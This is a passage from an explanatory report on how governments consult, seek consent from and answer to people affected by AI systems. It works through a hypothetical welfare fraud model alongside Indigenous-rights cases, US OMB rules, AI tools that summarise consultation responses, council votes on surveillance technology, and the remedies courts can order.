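Reasons are useful only if they link specific comments to specific decisions. A department could write "We listened carefully to concerns about accuracy" after any consultation. The welfare department could instead write that 340 people asked it to keep paying claimants during checks, that it agreed to do so for the first six weeks, and that it refused to go further because some investigations last a year. A claimant could dispute each of these statements, and a judge could check them against the department's records.

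Some governments already publish replies to comments. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, received 208 submissions on its draft policy for agencies' use of AI. OMB published a written explanation and response with the final policy, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

### What an agency could change about an AI system

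Developers can respond to consultation by rerouting a road or reducing the amount of oil a pipeline carries. There are more ways to change an AI system, and many of them are inexpensive.

| Accommodation | In the welfare department | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower purpose | The model looks only for undeclared jobs | Officials may widen the purpose later |
| Excluded groups or places | The department does not score people who are in hospital | Someone has to keep the list accurate |
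| Changed threshold | The model flags fewer claims | More fraud goes undetected |
| Human review | A caseworker who cannot see the score checks the file before any payment stops | It takes staff time |
| End date | Approval lapses after two years | The model can do harm until then |
| Independent monitor | An auditor acceptable to claimants' groups publishes error rates | The auditor needs the power to stop the model |

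Human review is the easiest of these changes to offer, but also the easiest to get wrong. If caseworkers see a high score first, many will presumably look for reasons to agree with it, so it matters that they can't see the score. Excluding hospital patients is closer to moving the road, because it responds to a specific complaint. A promise to "keep engaging with stakeholders" would add little to any of these changes.

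### What a higher threshold would cost

Claimants are likely to ask the department to flag fewer people. The model gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and the department had planned to flag any claim that scored above 70. In the earlier invented test, that setting would have wrongly flagged 7,600 of the 200,000 households. The table shows what might happen at other settings if 4,000 households were committing fraud.

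| Flag claims above | Households flagged | Honest households flagged | Frauds found | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 10,000 | 7,600 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| 90 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 would spare 4,400 honest households a check, but the department would miss 600 more frauds. About seven households would be spared for each extra fraud missed. Raising it from 80 to 90 would spare fewer than three households for each extra fraud missed.

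Suppose an undetected fraud eventually costs the department £15,000 and a check costs £150 in staff time. Raising the threshold to 80 would lose £9 million to fraud and save £750,000 on checks. The department could reasonably refuse to raise it, because the net cost would be £8.25 million, or £1,875 for each honest household spared a check.

Continuing to pay everyone during checks may be a cheaper way to help. If a check takes six weeks and the average payment is £200 a week, the department would pay the 2,400 fraudulent households £1,200 each, and would lose £2.88 million if it recovered none of it. That is about £380 for each of the 7,600 honest households, all of which would keep their rent money but still have to go through an intrusive check. Claimants may well prefer this to a higher threshold, but the department won't know unless it shows them both sets of figures and asks.

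A higher threshold might not satisfy disabled claimants either. At a threshold of 80, the model might wrongly flag 3.3 per cent of honest disabled claimants, down from 7.1 per cent, and 1.2 per cent of other honest claimants, down from 3.1 per cent. Disabled people would be much less likely to face a needless check, but their risk would rise from 2.3 to 2.7 times that of other claimants. To reduce that gap, the department would probably have to find out which data cause it and change the model.

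With these calculations, the department could explain a refusal in terms that people can check. The calculations don't determine how much weight to give an honest household's six weeks of worry.

### Feedback on AI in US federal agencies

A US federal agency with a similar model would have to follow an explicit rule on feedback. The rule is one of the minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in OMB's memo M-25-21, which replaced the 2024 policy in April 2025. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists described the memo as the current guidance and said it leaves more to agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services, and the memo presumes that detecting fraud in government services is high-impact. An agency that does not follow the minimum practices must stop using the system.

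One of those practices is to "consult and incorporate feedback from end users and the public". OMB requires agencies to give people an option to submit feedback, "where appropriate", and to use it to inform their decisions about the AI. But it only recommends methods for doing so, including public hearings, watching people use the system, customer surveys and a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet. An agency could argue that a comment box on its website was enough, and the memo does not require it to publish the comments or explain what it changed.

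Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the rule if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although people should be able to opt out "when possible" and the agency should follow the practices "where practicable". The welfare department's six-month regional pilot might qualify, in which case the department could start withholding money before asking anyone for feedback. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification.

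Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required most of them to report every high-impact use individually in their annual inventories. The inventories are useful for showing the public which systems exist, but they are much weaker evidence of compliance with the feedback rule, because an agency can truthfully report that it collected feedback without having changed anything in response.

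### Sidewalk Toronto

Better attendance and more elaborate workshops don't ensure that a plan changes in response to what people say. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, an agency set up by three levels of government, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a neighbourhood full of sensors and automated services on 12 acres of the city's lakefront. The land is in the treaty territory of the Mississaugas of the Credit First Nation. Sidewalk Labs consulted widely, and an Indigenous design workshop in 2018 produced 14 recommendations.

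The company published a plan of about 1,500 pages in June 2019. That October the elder Duke Redbird and the architect Calvin Brook, who had both been involved in the workshop, complained to Waterfront Toronto that the plan had adopted none of the 14 recommendations. Redbird considered the exercise tokenistic. A one-page list of the recommendations, with the company's answer to each, would have let readers judge whether that was fair, and the company would have had to write it before publishing the plan.

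Waterfront Toronto had more success in the same month. It got Sidewalk Labs to limit the project to the original 12 acres, instead of the 190 the company had wanted, and to store personal data in Canada. Unlike the workshop participants, the agency could end the project if the company refused. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

### When AI reads the replies

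Governments have begun to use AI to read consultation responses. If a language model sorts the responses and officials read only its summary, it is unclear whether anyone has conscientiously considered the responses.

The UK government has built a tool called Consult, which generates a list of themes for each consultation question. Officials review the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in *Consult Evaluation* on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong themes and missed ones. If the tool finds themes A and B in a response and the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

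Consult's average score was 0.76, and the reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. This compares well with an earlier test in which two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62 per cent of the time. The most common themes were also in nearly the same order whether Consult or the reviewers assigned them.

A larger test had a better result. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 when compared with two groups of experts, and the groups scored 0.74 when compared with each other.

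The Department for Transport has its own tool, which has analysed 200,000 responses. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) found no evidence that the tool was less accurate for particular demographic groups. The tool scored 0.75 at assigning themes when it and people worked separately, and 0.93 in live pilots, where researchers started from its answers and corrected the ones they disagreed with. The tests used different consultations, but part of the gap may arise because people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. This may also have raised Consult's score in Scotland, where reviewers also saw its answers first.

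The tools are therefore about as good as people at sorting replies into known themes, but they seem to be worse at noticing new ones. In the Scottish test, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times for points outside the list of themes, and Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way of marking negative comments, and most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that the tool first produced. The Department for Transport's tool found about 75 per cent of the themes that people found when it worked without help, and 90 per cent in live pilots. The department still recommends that people review the themes.

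One purpose of consultation is to reveal harms that officials have missed, and a tool that sorts replies by theme can hide them. Suppose a hospital social worker tells the welfare department that its model flags frequent changes of address as suspicious, including those of patients who move between hospital and a relative's home. The tool might file this under "concerns about accuracy" with 900 other replies. Its ranking of themes would be correct, but the department would not learn about the specific problem the social worker had found.

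English courts do not expect ministers to read every reply, and ministers may rely on officials' summaries as long as these do not leave out something the minister has to consider. Replacing the official with a language model doesn't obviously change that test, and a person can miss the social worker's point too. But someone should have read it at some stage. Reviewers in the Scottish test spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. At that speed, checking 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours, but the experts on the water review spent 22 hours checking the results, so they must have left most of the tool's sorting unchecked. The team did read the stakeholders' responses in full. This made sense if stakeholders had the most detailed evidence, but it gave organisations a closer reading than members of the public.

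Canada's experience shows a different risk, that the public may be unable to check whether a summary reflects the responses. In October 2025 Canada's innovation department, ISED, consulted the public for 30 days on a new AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* (2026) reports that the department used four language models to read the responses and find common themes. ISED said that human reviewers had made sure the system sorted responses correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, ISED did not explain how it had measured this, and its summary did not give the number of people who held each view.

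BetaKit, a technology news site, searched the published responses for keywords and found words about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 per cent. The method is crude, because someone who mentions "ethics" may not be worried about it, but it gives readers a rough idea of how often people raised each subject, which the official summary did not.

The government also used AI to analyse 32 reports from its expert advisers. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared the reports with the official summary. He found that the experts disagreed about how quickly and broadly to regulate AI, while the summary presented trust as a settled aim. Geist used chatbots for his own summaries, so his comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the government's analysis. Officials, rather than the AI, may also have played down the disagreement.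 He could make the comparison only because the government had published the experts' reports.

AI can also help officials to take replies seriously. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report on a UK vaping consultation that received 118,756 responses in 2023. The health department identified 76 per cent of them as fraudulent, and almost all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported the plans. Without bot detection, officials would have badly misjudged public opinion. But a filter can also discard genuine replies, and may be more likely to do so when people have used a chatbot to improve their English.

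The welfare department's consultation would be much smaller. If 3 per cent of its 200,000 households replied, it would have 6,000 responses. At two minutes each, reading them would take 200 hours, a week's work for five people, and would cost little compared with a national contract. The department could then use an AI tool to look for themes in the replies that its staff had missed.

The department could also let people correct its record of what they said. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes a tool that transcribes group discussions and lets participants challenge its interpretation while they are still in the room. Similarly, the department could send everyone who replied a short note of the points it had recorded from them. If the social worker's note said only "concerned about accuracy", she could write back and explain the problem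 with the addresses again.

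## Consent and the power to refuse

A department that answers every objection and changes its plan still makes the final decision. If it needed consent, the people affected could stop the plan. Consultation rules concerning Indigenous peoples have gone furthest toward requiring consent, although courts and Indigenous leaders disagree about how far they go.

### Free, prior and informed consent, word by word

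Under Articles 19 and 32(2) of UNDRIP, States must "consult and cooperate in good faith" with the peoples concerned "in order to obtain" their consent. Article 19 applies to laws and administrative measures, and Article 32(2) to projects affecting land and resources.

| Word | What it requires | How the welfare department could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No threats, bribes or manipulation, and no going around the people's own leaders | Claimants fear that objecting will bring an investigator to their door |
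| Prior | Asking before the state adopts a measure (Article 19) or approves a project (Article 32(2)) | It asks after signing the contract |
| Informed | People understand the plan and its likely effects, in a language they use | It sends only the vendor's brochure |
| Consent | A collective decision to agree, reached through the people's own institutions | It counts silence, or attendance at a meeting, as agreement |

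Accommodation differs from consent in who makes the final choice. Suppose a First Nation objects to the fraud model, and the department responds by removing housing records from the data. That is accommodation, and the department decides whether it has done enough. If the department needed consent, the First Nation would decide, and could agree on condition that the housing records stay out or refuse to let the department score its members at all.

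Article 19 doesn't mention land, and people don't have to prove a right before it applies. Read literally, it would cover every tax law, since Indigenous people pay taxes too. In a 2009 report, James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, suggested limiting the duty to consult to decisions that may affect Indigenous peoples in ways that others in society do not feel. A national fraud-detection model would not meet that test merely because some claimants are Indigenous, but it might if it had learned from the records of investigators who concentrated on Indigenous communities.

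### Saramaka and Sarayaku

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against Latin American and Caribbean states that accept its jurisdiction, went further than UNDRIP's formula in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery and settled in Suriname's interior. The government had let companies log and mine in their territory without their agreement. The Court held that the state had to consult the Saramaka early, according to their customs and with the aim of reaching agreement. For large projects that would have a major impact on their territory, the state also had to obtain their free, prior and informed consent.

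The Court gave a reason that does not depend on who owns the land. It quoted an earlier UN rapporteur, who found that large projects often cause profound changes, including eviction, illness and the loss of what people need to survive, which the authorities in charge neither understand nor foresee. If officials can't predict the harm, their promise to limit it is less reliable, which strengthens the case for letting the people who would suffer it decide.

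The rule's weakness is its threshold. A government that wants a mine has an interest in calling the mine's impact minor, just as the Crown has an interest in finding a claim weak under *Haida Nation*. The Court partly addressed this problem by requiring independent and technically capable bodies to assess a project's environmental and social impact first.

Five years later, in *Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Court held that consultation must be prior, informed, culturally appropriate, in good faith and aimed at agreement. Ecuador had signed a contract in 1996 that let a consortium explore for oil in the Amazon, mostly on land belonging to the Kichwa people of Sarayaku. The company offered money and medical care in return for support, and left more than a tonne of explosives in the forest after its seismic survey. The Court considered bribing leaders, setting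 up rival ones and negotiating with individual community members to be incompatible with good faith.

The Court also held that a state can't avoid its duty to consult by delegating consultation to a private company, least of all the one that wants the project. This seems stricter than the Canadian rule, which lets companies do much of the practical work while the Crown remains responsible. A welfare department following *Sarayaku* would have to run the meetings itself and keep its vendor in a supporting role.

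The Sarayaku had refused the project throughout, but the Court did not rule that Ecuador needed their consent. It ordered the state to consult them properly about any future project. Neither ruling binds Canada or the United States, which have not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

### Kebaowek and the nuclear landfill

A Canadian judge had to decide what consent means in a dispute over radioactive waste. In January 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved a landfill for low-level waste at Chalk River, Ontario, a research site on land the government had taken in the 1940s. The Kebaowek First Nation, whose traditional territory includes the site, had asked for hearings in its community, more than ten minutes for oral submissions, and time to share traditional knowledge. The commission did not act on these requests. It also said it had no power to decide how UNDRIP applied in Canadian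 law.

In *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025), Justice Blackhawk of the Federal Court found both the commission's approach to UNDRIP and its consultation flawed. She reasoned that Canada's 2021 statute on UNDRIP had to have some effect. The landfill clearly fell under Article 29(2), which says that no one may store or dispose of hazardous materials on Indigenous lands without free, prior and informed consent. She concluded that this standard requires deep consultation and negotiations aimed at mutual agreement, but is "not a veto or a right to a particular outcome". She sent the matter back to the commission.

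Her ruling would have raised the minimum that the Crown owes. Under *Haida Nation*, a weak claim or a minor harm may call for little more than notice, but she described consent as a standard that does not vary. Administrative Law Matters' *The Intersection of International and Domestic Law in Relation to Consultation* (2025) called the judgment a contender for the most significant public law decision of the year. It also suggested that the commission was inflexible partly because it was confused about whether it had to consult Kebaowek alone or a wider collective.

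On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling. According to *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (Mach, 2026), Justice Webb held that the 2021 statute provides a framework for putting UNDRIP's articles into effect but does not do so immediately. The state must resolve any inconsistencies in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples, and he held that the commission was right to follow the existing case law in the meantime. Mach notes that this appears to depart from a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that the statute had brought UNDRIP into Canada's positive law.

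One of Kebaowek's lawyers pointed out that the commission may still choose to consider UNDRIP. In November, First Peoples Law (2026), a law firm that represents First Nations, listed a news report that Kebaowek had turned to the Supreme Court. Justice Blackhawk's reading of consent has no legal force for now, but it is still one of the most detailed attempts by a Canadian judge to define the word. The landfill also faces an obstacle in a separate case about species at risk, in which the Federal Court of Appeal sent a decision back to the minister (Persaud, *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*).

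### Whether consent includes a veto

Governments that deny a veto first point to the wording. "In order to obtain" describes an aim, which a state can pursue honestly and still not achieve. Anaya wrote in 2009 that the declaration makes consent the objective of consultation and does not give Indigenous peoples a general "veto power". The practical argument is that if every group consulted about the Trans Mountain pipeline had held a veto, a single group could have overruled all the others. The judges in *Coldwater* had a similar concern.

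The strongest reply also comes from UNDRIP's wording, which does not use "in order to obtain" everywhere. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29(2) uses similar language about hazardous waste. The drafters evidently knew how to write a stricter rule. Kebaowek therefore had the best available text for a right to refuse, but still got a right to a process. Zillmann, Moffatt and Lavell observe in *FPIC in focus* that this reading contradicts the views of some First Nations peoples, campaign groups and commentators, particularly on Article 29(2).

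Justice Blackhawk relied on Article 46(2), which lets states limit the rights in the declaration, but only in ways that are non-discriminatory and strictly necessary to protect other people's rights or to meet the "most compelling requirements of a democratic society". A right that the state may limit on those terms is still a right, just as a homeowner can refuse to sell to the government even though the government may be able to take the house if it proves a public need and pays compensation.

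People arguing over the word "veto" often overlook this middle position, in which a refusal stands unless the state can justify overriding it. Canadian law already works this way where a people has proved title to land. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court held that governments must either obtain the title holders' consent or justify the intrusion by showing that its objective is compelling and substantial and its harm proportionate. Governments usually quote a line from Anaya's 2009 report that favours them more than the report as a whole does. Anaya thought a significant, direct impact on Indigenous peoples' lives or territories created a strong presumption that a measure should not proceed without consent. This seems the most convincing reading of Article 29(2) because it gives effect to both the ban and the exceptions.

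Many Indigenous advocates would consider even that too weak. Kebaowek's chief, Lance Haymond, said that when governments decide about his people's lands "without our free, prior and informed consent, reconciliation remains an empty promise". The objection is partly about bargaining, since officials who know they can go ahead anyway only need to offer what they can spare, and the community has little reason to reveal which terms it would accept.

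Governments can answer that a right to proper consultation gives communities bargaining power. The Inuit of Clyde River stopped seismic testing without a veto, and First Nations won better conditions on the Trans Mountain pipeline expansion after a court quashed the first approval. But both groups needed lawyers to show that officials had made mistakes. If a government consults carefully, it owes communities nothing more, however strongly they object.

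A harder objection is that refusing can burden other people. At Chalk River the waste already exists, and Justice Blackhawk accepted that the current storage of older waste falls short of modern standards. Rejecting one site does not mean rejecting safe storage, but if the community at every possible site could refuse, the waste might stay where it is. Kebaowek could fairly reply that it did not choose to have a nuclear laboratory on its territory. That seems a good reason to make the government look harder for another site, though there may not be one.

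This objection is much weaker for many uses of AI. A pipeline needs every kilometre of its route, whereas a fraud model still works if it skips some people. If 4 per cent of the welfare department's 200,000 households are Indigenous and all opted out, the department could score the other 192,000 and check those 8,000 as it does now.

### Mines that needed a yes

British Columbia has agreed to let some First Nations refuse projects. Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026) describes the province's agreement of 15 July 2026 with the Simpcw First Nation about a proposed open-pit copper mine north-east of Kamloops. The province and the Simpcw will each assess the project, and it can't proceed within an agreed area unless the Simpcw consent. The agreement is not a finding that the Simpcw hold title to the land.

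The Tahltan have used similar agreements twice and consented both times. In January 2026 their government consented to the Eskay Creek mine, subject to 38 legally binding conditions. In May it consented to an expansion of the Red Chris mine, after helping develop 12 conditions that include a plan for monitoring Tahltan people's health. Bennett Jones says these certificates show how a community's objectives can shape a project.

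These cases are good evidence that people with the power to refuse don't always use it, and that companies will accept many conditions to get consent. But two cases can't show how often people would refuse, and governments are probably more willing to sign such agreements where they expect consent. The province signed these agreements under DRIPA, and a legislature can take away a power that depends on a statute. The new government plans to repeal DRIPA, and it is not clear how repeal would affect the agreements.

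### Indigenous claims to govern AI and data

Indigenous advocates increasingly ask for the same power over AI. An article in the UN's magazine, the UN Chronicle, published on 3 September 2026, called for consent throughout the design, deployment, evaluation and revision of AI systems (United Nations, 2026). It carries a notice that the views are its writers' own, so it is not an official UN position. It raises the questions of who defines the categories in a dataset, who benefits, and who has "the power to say no". It also argues that Indigenous people should sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, and that some knowledge should never become data.

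Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian activist and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, makes a broader demand in Dialogue Earth's *Q&A*. She wants Indigenous peoples' consent to be required for any AI system, policy or infrastructure project that affects them, their data or their territories, from mining the minerals to deploying the tools. For a data centre or a mine on Indigenous land, this is an ordinary Article 32(2) claim. Her argument about data is newer, because privacy law mostly protects individuals, while a language or a body of knowledge about plants belongs to a community, and no single member can give up the community's rights to it.

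Two sets of principles apply that idea by letting communities decide what happens to data about them. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Neither set is binding in itself. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) summarises both and calls for regulators to turn them into law. Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) similarly recommends formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people in Australian AI governance.

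Vidanaarachchi and colleagues describe two failures. An eye-screening tool wrongly flagged many Aboriginal patients, probably because it was trained only on data from Chinese clinics. In New Zealand, a child protection algorithm referred Māori children far more often than case numbers justified. Community control of data might not have prevented either problem, since the screening tool's developers used no Aboriginal data. Requiring consent to deployment would have helped more, because a community could have insisted on a local test first.

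A community that holds its own data needs no new law to refuse requests for it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, turned down a company that wanted its Māori-language recordings, and instead built its own speech recognition system. OpenAI later released Whisper, a speech model it had trained partly on Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku's refusal protected its archive but gave it no say over what others could collect elsewhere.

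Developers could object that nobody can find every passage of Indigenous knowledge in billions of web pages, or ask thousands of peoples about each one. This is a serious objection for general models, though developers could still exclude archives that a community has identified. It is much weaker when a public agency plans to use a particular system on a known community.

The welfare department would face a different difficulty because claimants apply for benefits as individuals. A First Nation might refuse to let the department score its members, while some members would prefer the model to an investigator's hunches. Some members live in cities and may have little contact with the nation's government. The department would also have to record who belongs to which nation, which some people may not want it to know. It could instead ask members to identify themselves if they want the nation's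 decision to cover them. That would protect their privacy, but members who never heard of the choice would be scored like everyone else.

### Council votes on surveillance technology

Most people affected by AI do not belong to a group that has such a right. German works councils come closest, because they have co-determination rights over monitoring technology. For the general public, the best-known model is a group of American local laws on police surveillance.

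Santa Clara County, California, adopted the first of these surveillance oversight laws in 2016. The American Civil Liberties Union then promoted a model law, and more than 20 cities and counties have adopted some version. The details vary, but usually a police department that wants a new surveillance tool must publish a report on its likely effects and a policy for its use. The elected council then holds a public hearing and votes. Under the model law, the council should approve the tool only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the policy protects civil rights. If the tool is approved, the police report every year on how they use it.

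Unlike consultation under the Gunning principles, this procedure gives somebody outside the police the power to refuse. Elected bodies have used this kind of power. In 2014, before Oakland had such a law, protests led its council to restrict a planned citywide surveillance centre to the port. In November 2022, under a similar California law on military equipment, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that let police robots use deadly force in extreme circumstances. The board reversed its decision a week later after a public outcry.

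San Diego's council approved thousands of "smart" streetlights in 2016 as an energy-saving project, and residents learned only later that police were using the built-in cameras. The city responded with a surveillance ordinance and a privacy advisory board. When the police asked in 2023 for a new network of streetlight cameras with licence plate readers, the board recommended rejecting it, but the council approved it.

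Outright refusals appear to be uncommon, but cases like these don't establish how often councils refuse or amend proposals, because routine approvals rarely make the news. A low refusal rate would also be hard to interpret. Police may drop or narrow a proposal they expect to lose, and the law would then have succeeded in a way that voting records don't show.

Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and compared it with those of five other cities. They found that, in notable cases, city staff had not identified the technologies they were describing as reliant on algorithms or machine learning. A council that isn't told a system uses AI can't make an informed decision about it.

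Some cities have also weakened their laws. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets police start using a new surveillance technology and submit a policy for approval up to a year later. The supervisors can still stop it, but they now have to take away a tool that officers already use. The French judges objected to late consultation for the same reason. San Diego narrowed its ordinance in the same year so that fewer technologies need review. Even when a city refuses a technology, its police may still get access to it through other forces. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches that their own cities prohibited.

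### Whether an elected vote can stand in for consent

The case for a vote by elected officials is that the public can remove the people who hold the power to refuse. A vote also avoids the problem of deciding who speaks for 200,000 households, and it prevents any single household from blocking a system that most people want. A legislature that voted on the welfare department's model before the purchase could also make disclosure of the error rates a condition of approval.

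Council members represent all their voters, but a system's burdens may fall on a few. Suppose a city council has 11 members, each elected by a district, and the police want to put cameras in two districts. The other nine members can approve the plan although few of their voters will walk past a camera every day. Those voters may gain from lower crime while residents of the two districts give up their privacy. Consent is meant to prevent this by giving the people who bear the harm the power to refuse. The same problem can arise with systems that detect benefit fraud, because claimants are a minority almost everywhere and a promise to catch fraud tends to be popular with everyone else.

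A vote by elected representatives therefore works best as a substitute for consent when most voters would be subject to the system, as with a tax office's chatbot. When the harm is concentrated, a vote gives the system democratic authority but not the consent of the people who bear the harm. A legislature could partly address this by giving them a qualified power of refusal. For example, if an elected body of claimants rejected the model, the government might have to win a two-thirds vote and publish its reasons before going ahead. This would resemble the middle position on UNDRIP, since the refusal would stand unless the state could justify overriding it.

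The objection to letting claimants refuse a model is that they all have an interest in fewer checks, including the small number committing fraud, and taxpayers have a legitimate interest too. This is a good reason to allow an override, but not to ignore the refusal. A claimants' body could lose credibility if it rejected every proposal. A department that repeatedly sought overrides would have to explain why it could not design a model that claimants would accept.

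Even a unanimous vote in the legislature would not count as an Indigenous nation's consent. Article 19 requires the state to seek consent through the people's own representative institutions, and a national parliament is not one of them. If the fraud model would affect a nation differently from everyone else, the department would have to seek that nation's consent separately.

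## What courts can do when consultation fails

Claimants who cannot refuse the welfare department's fraud model would have to go to court if the department consulted them badly. The judge would decide whether the department had broken the law and, if so, choose a remedy. Claimants who win may still get a remedy that changes very little.

### The remedies

A declaration is a court's formal statement that a public body acted unlawfully or owes a duty. It does not cancel a decision, although governments usually act on it. Ms Moseley won only a declaration against Haringey, and the council's tax scheme continued. Declarations are more useful for changing how officials behave in future. In 2025 the Alberta Court of Appeal let the Mikisew Cree First Nation's challenge to the province's whole consultation system go to trial. Mondaq's *Alberta Court of Appeal Confirms Systemic Challenges to Alberta's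 Consultation Regime* notes that a claim threatening existing licences would raise different considerations, such as certainty for the companies that hold them.

A court can also order a public body to consult again, as in the KSM mine case. This gives people another chance to be heard, but officials may reach the same decision. In 2007, in a case brought by Greenpeace, an English judge ruled that the government had consulted unfairly before backing new nuclear power stations. Ministers held a new consultation that year and backed nuclear power again in January 2008.

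Quashing is a stronger remedy because it removes the decision's legal effect. On 13 May 2026, Justice Shaina Leonard quashed an official's approval of a petition for a referendum on Alberta's independence, according to JFK Law's *Treaty Rights and Alberta Separatism*. The petition's organiser had submitted the proposal only the previous December. Mandell Pinder's *Alberta Court Quashes Referendum Proposal* reports that the province's failure to consult First Nations was one of three grounds. Quashing worked well there because nobody had yet voted.

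Judges can suspend a project while a case or a consultation continues, as French courts have done with AI tools at work. They can also rule a decision unlawful but leave it in force while officials redo it, which American lawyers call remand without vacatur. Since 2022, English judges have also been able to delay a quashing order or limit its retroactive effect.

| Remedy | If the welfare department consulted unlawfully |
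|---|---|
| Declaration | The model keeps running unless the department decides to stop it |
| Order to consult again | Claimants get a proper hearing, perhaps while the flags continue |
| Quashing | The department loses its approval and must decide again, but may still owe the vendor fees |
| Suspension | Investigators get no new flags until the court lifts the order |
| Decision stays in force while redone | The flags continue, and the department has to correct its process |

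Judges usually weigh how serious the mistake was against the disruption that quashing the decision would cause. An English court must normally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that proper consultation would have led to much the same outcome for the claimant. The learners in Bromley got past this rule because a second decision to close their centre was at most probable, not highly likely. The rule saves public bodies from repeating consultations that would change nothing. But it also requires judges to guess what people would have said, and in a consultation about AI, the missing replies may be the ones that would have revealed the problem.

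### Standing Rock

The Dakota Access pipeline carries crude oil about 1,170 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a Missouri River reservoir, roughly half a mile upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux Reservation, which depends on the river for water. In July 2016, the tribe sued the Army Corps of Engineers, which controls the crossing.

The tribe first argued that the Corps had not consulted it properly about sacred sites. Judge James Boasberg, of the federal district court in Washington, refused to stop construction that September because he thought the Corps had probably done enough. After months of protest, the Obama administration withheld the easement, the right to cross federal land, so that the Corps could study other routes. The Trump administration reversed this decision. The Corps granted the easement in February 2017, and oil was flowing by June.

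The tribe did better with its arguments about environmental review. In June 2017 Boasberg held that the Corps had not properly considered how a spill would affect the tribe's fishing and hunting rights. He let the pipeline run while the Corps redid the analysis, partly because he thought the Corps might well be able to justify its decision. In March 2020 he found that the Corps had still not answered serious expert criticism on issues including leak detection and the operator's safety record, and ordered a full environmental impact statement. That July he set aside the easement and gave the company 30 days to shut down and empty the pipeline.

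The company never had to shut the pipeline down. An appeals court blocked the shutdown order in August. In January 2021 it upheld the loss of the easement, but held that Boasberg could not close the pipeline without applying the stricter test for an injunction, which requires the people seeking it to show that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm. In May he ruled that the tribes had not shown this, because they had not proved that a serious spill was likely. The pipeline now crossed federal land without an easement, and the Corps let it stay. The Corps published a draft impact statement in September 2023, more than six years after oil began flowing.

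The tribe won an important point of law and got the study it had asked for, but oil kept flowing through the pipeline. Its best chance of stopping the pipeline came before the pipeline opened, when the ruling in its favour was weakest. People challenging an AI system face the same problem if an agency can put it into use within weeks.

The welfare department's claimants might get an injunction more easily, though. A spill was a possible future event, whereas a fraud model that wrongly flags 7,600 households would do harm every week, and a court could see that harm in the department's own records. The claimants would still need evidence of lasting harm, because the department would argue that it can repay the money later.

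### Deference, deadlines and cost

Judges in consultation cases defer to officials on matters that officials understand better. They will usually accept a regulator's estimate of a river's flow, and they would probably accept an agency's estimate of a model's accuracy if the agency had tested the model sensibly. In the Greenpeace case, the judge said a consultation is unlawfully unfair only if something has gone "clearly and radically" wrong. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal similarly deferred to the cabinet over the renewed Trans Mountain talks.

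By deferring to officials, judges avoid running pipelines and benefits systems themselves. But the officials whose estimates they accept are often the ones who failed to consult. Opponents can contest an estimate only with their own evidence, which a proper consultation might have helped them gather.

Deadlines are a particular problem with AI. In England, people must apply for judicial review promptly and within three months of the grounds arising, although a judge can extend this. Alberta allows six months. Such limits let a public body get on with its plans, but people may not notice the decision in time. A claimant whom the model flags in its second year may learn only then that the department bought it. She could challenge the decision to stop her payment, but she would need the court's permission to challenge the purchase so late.

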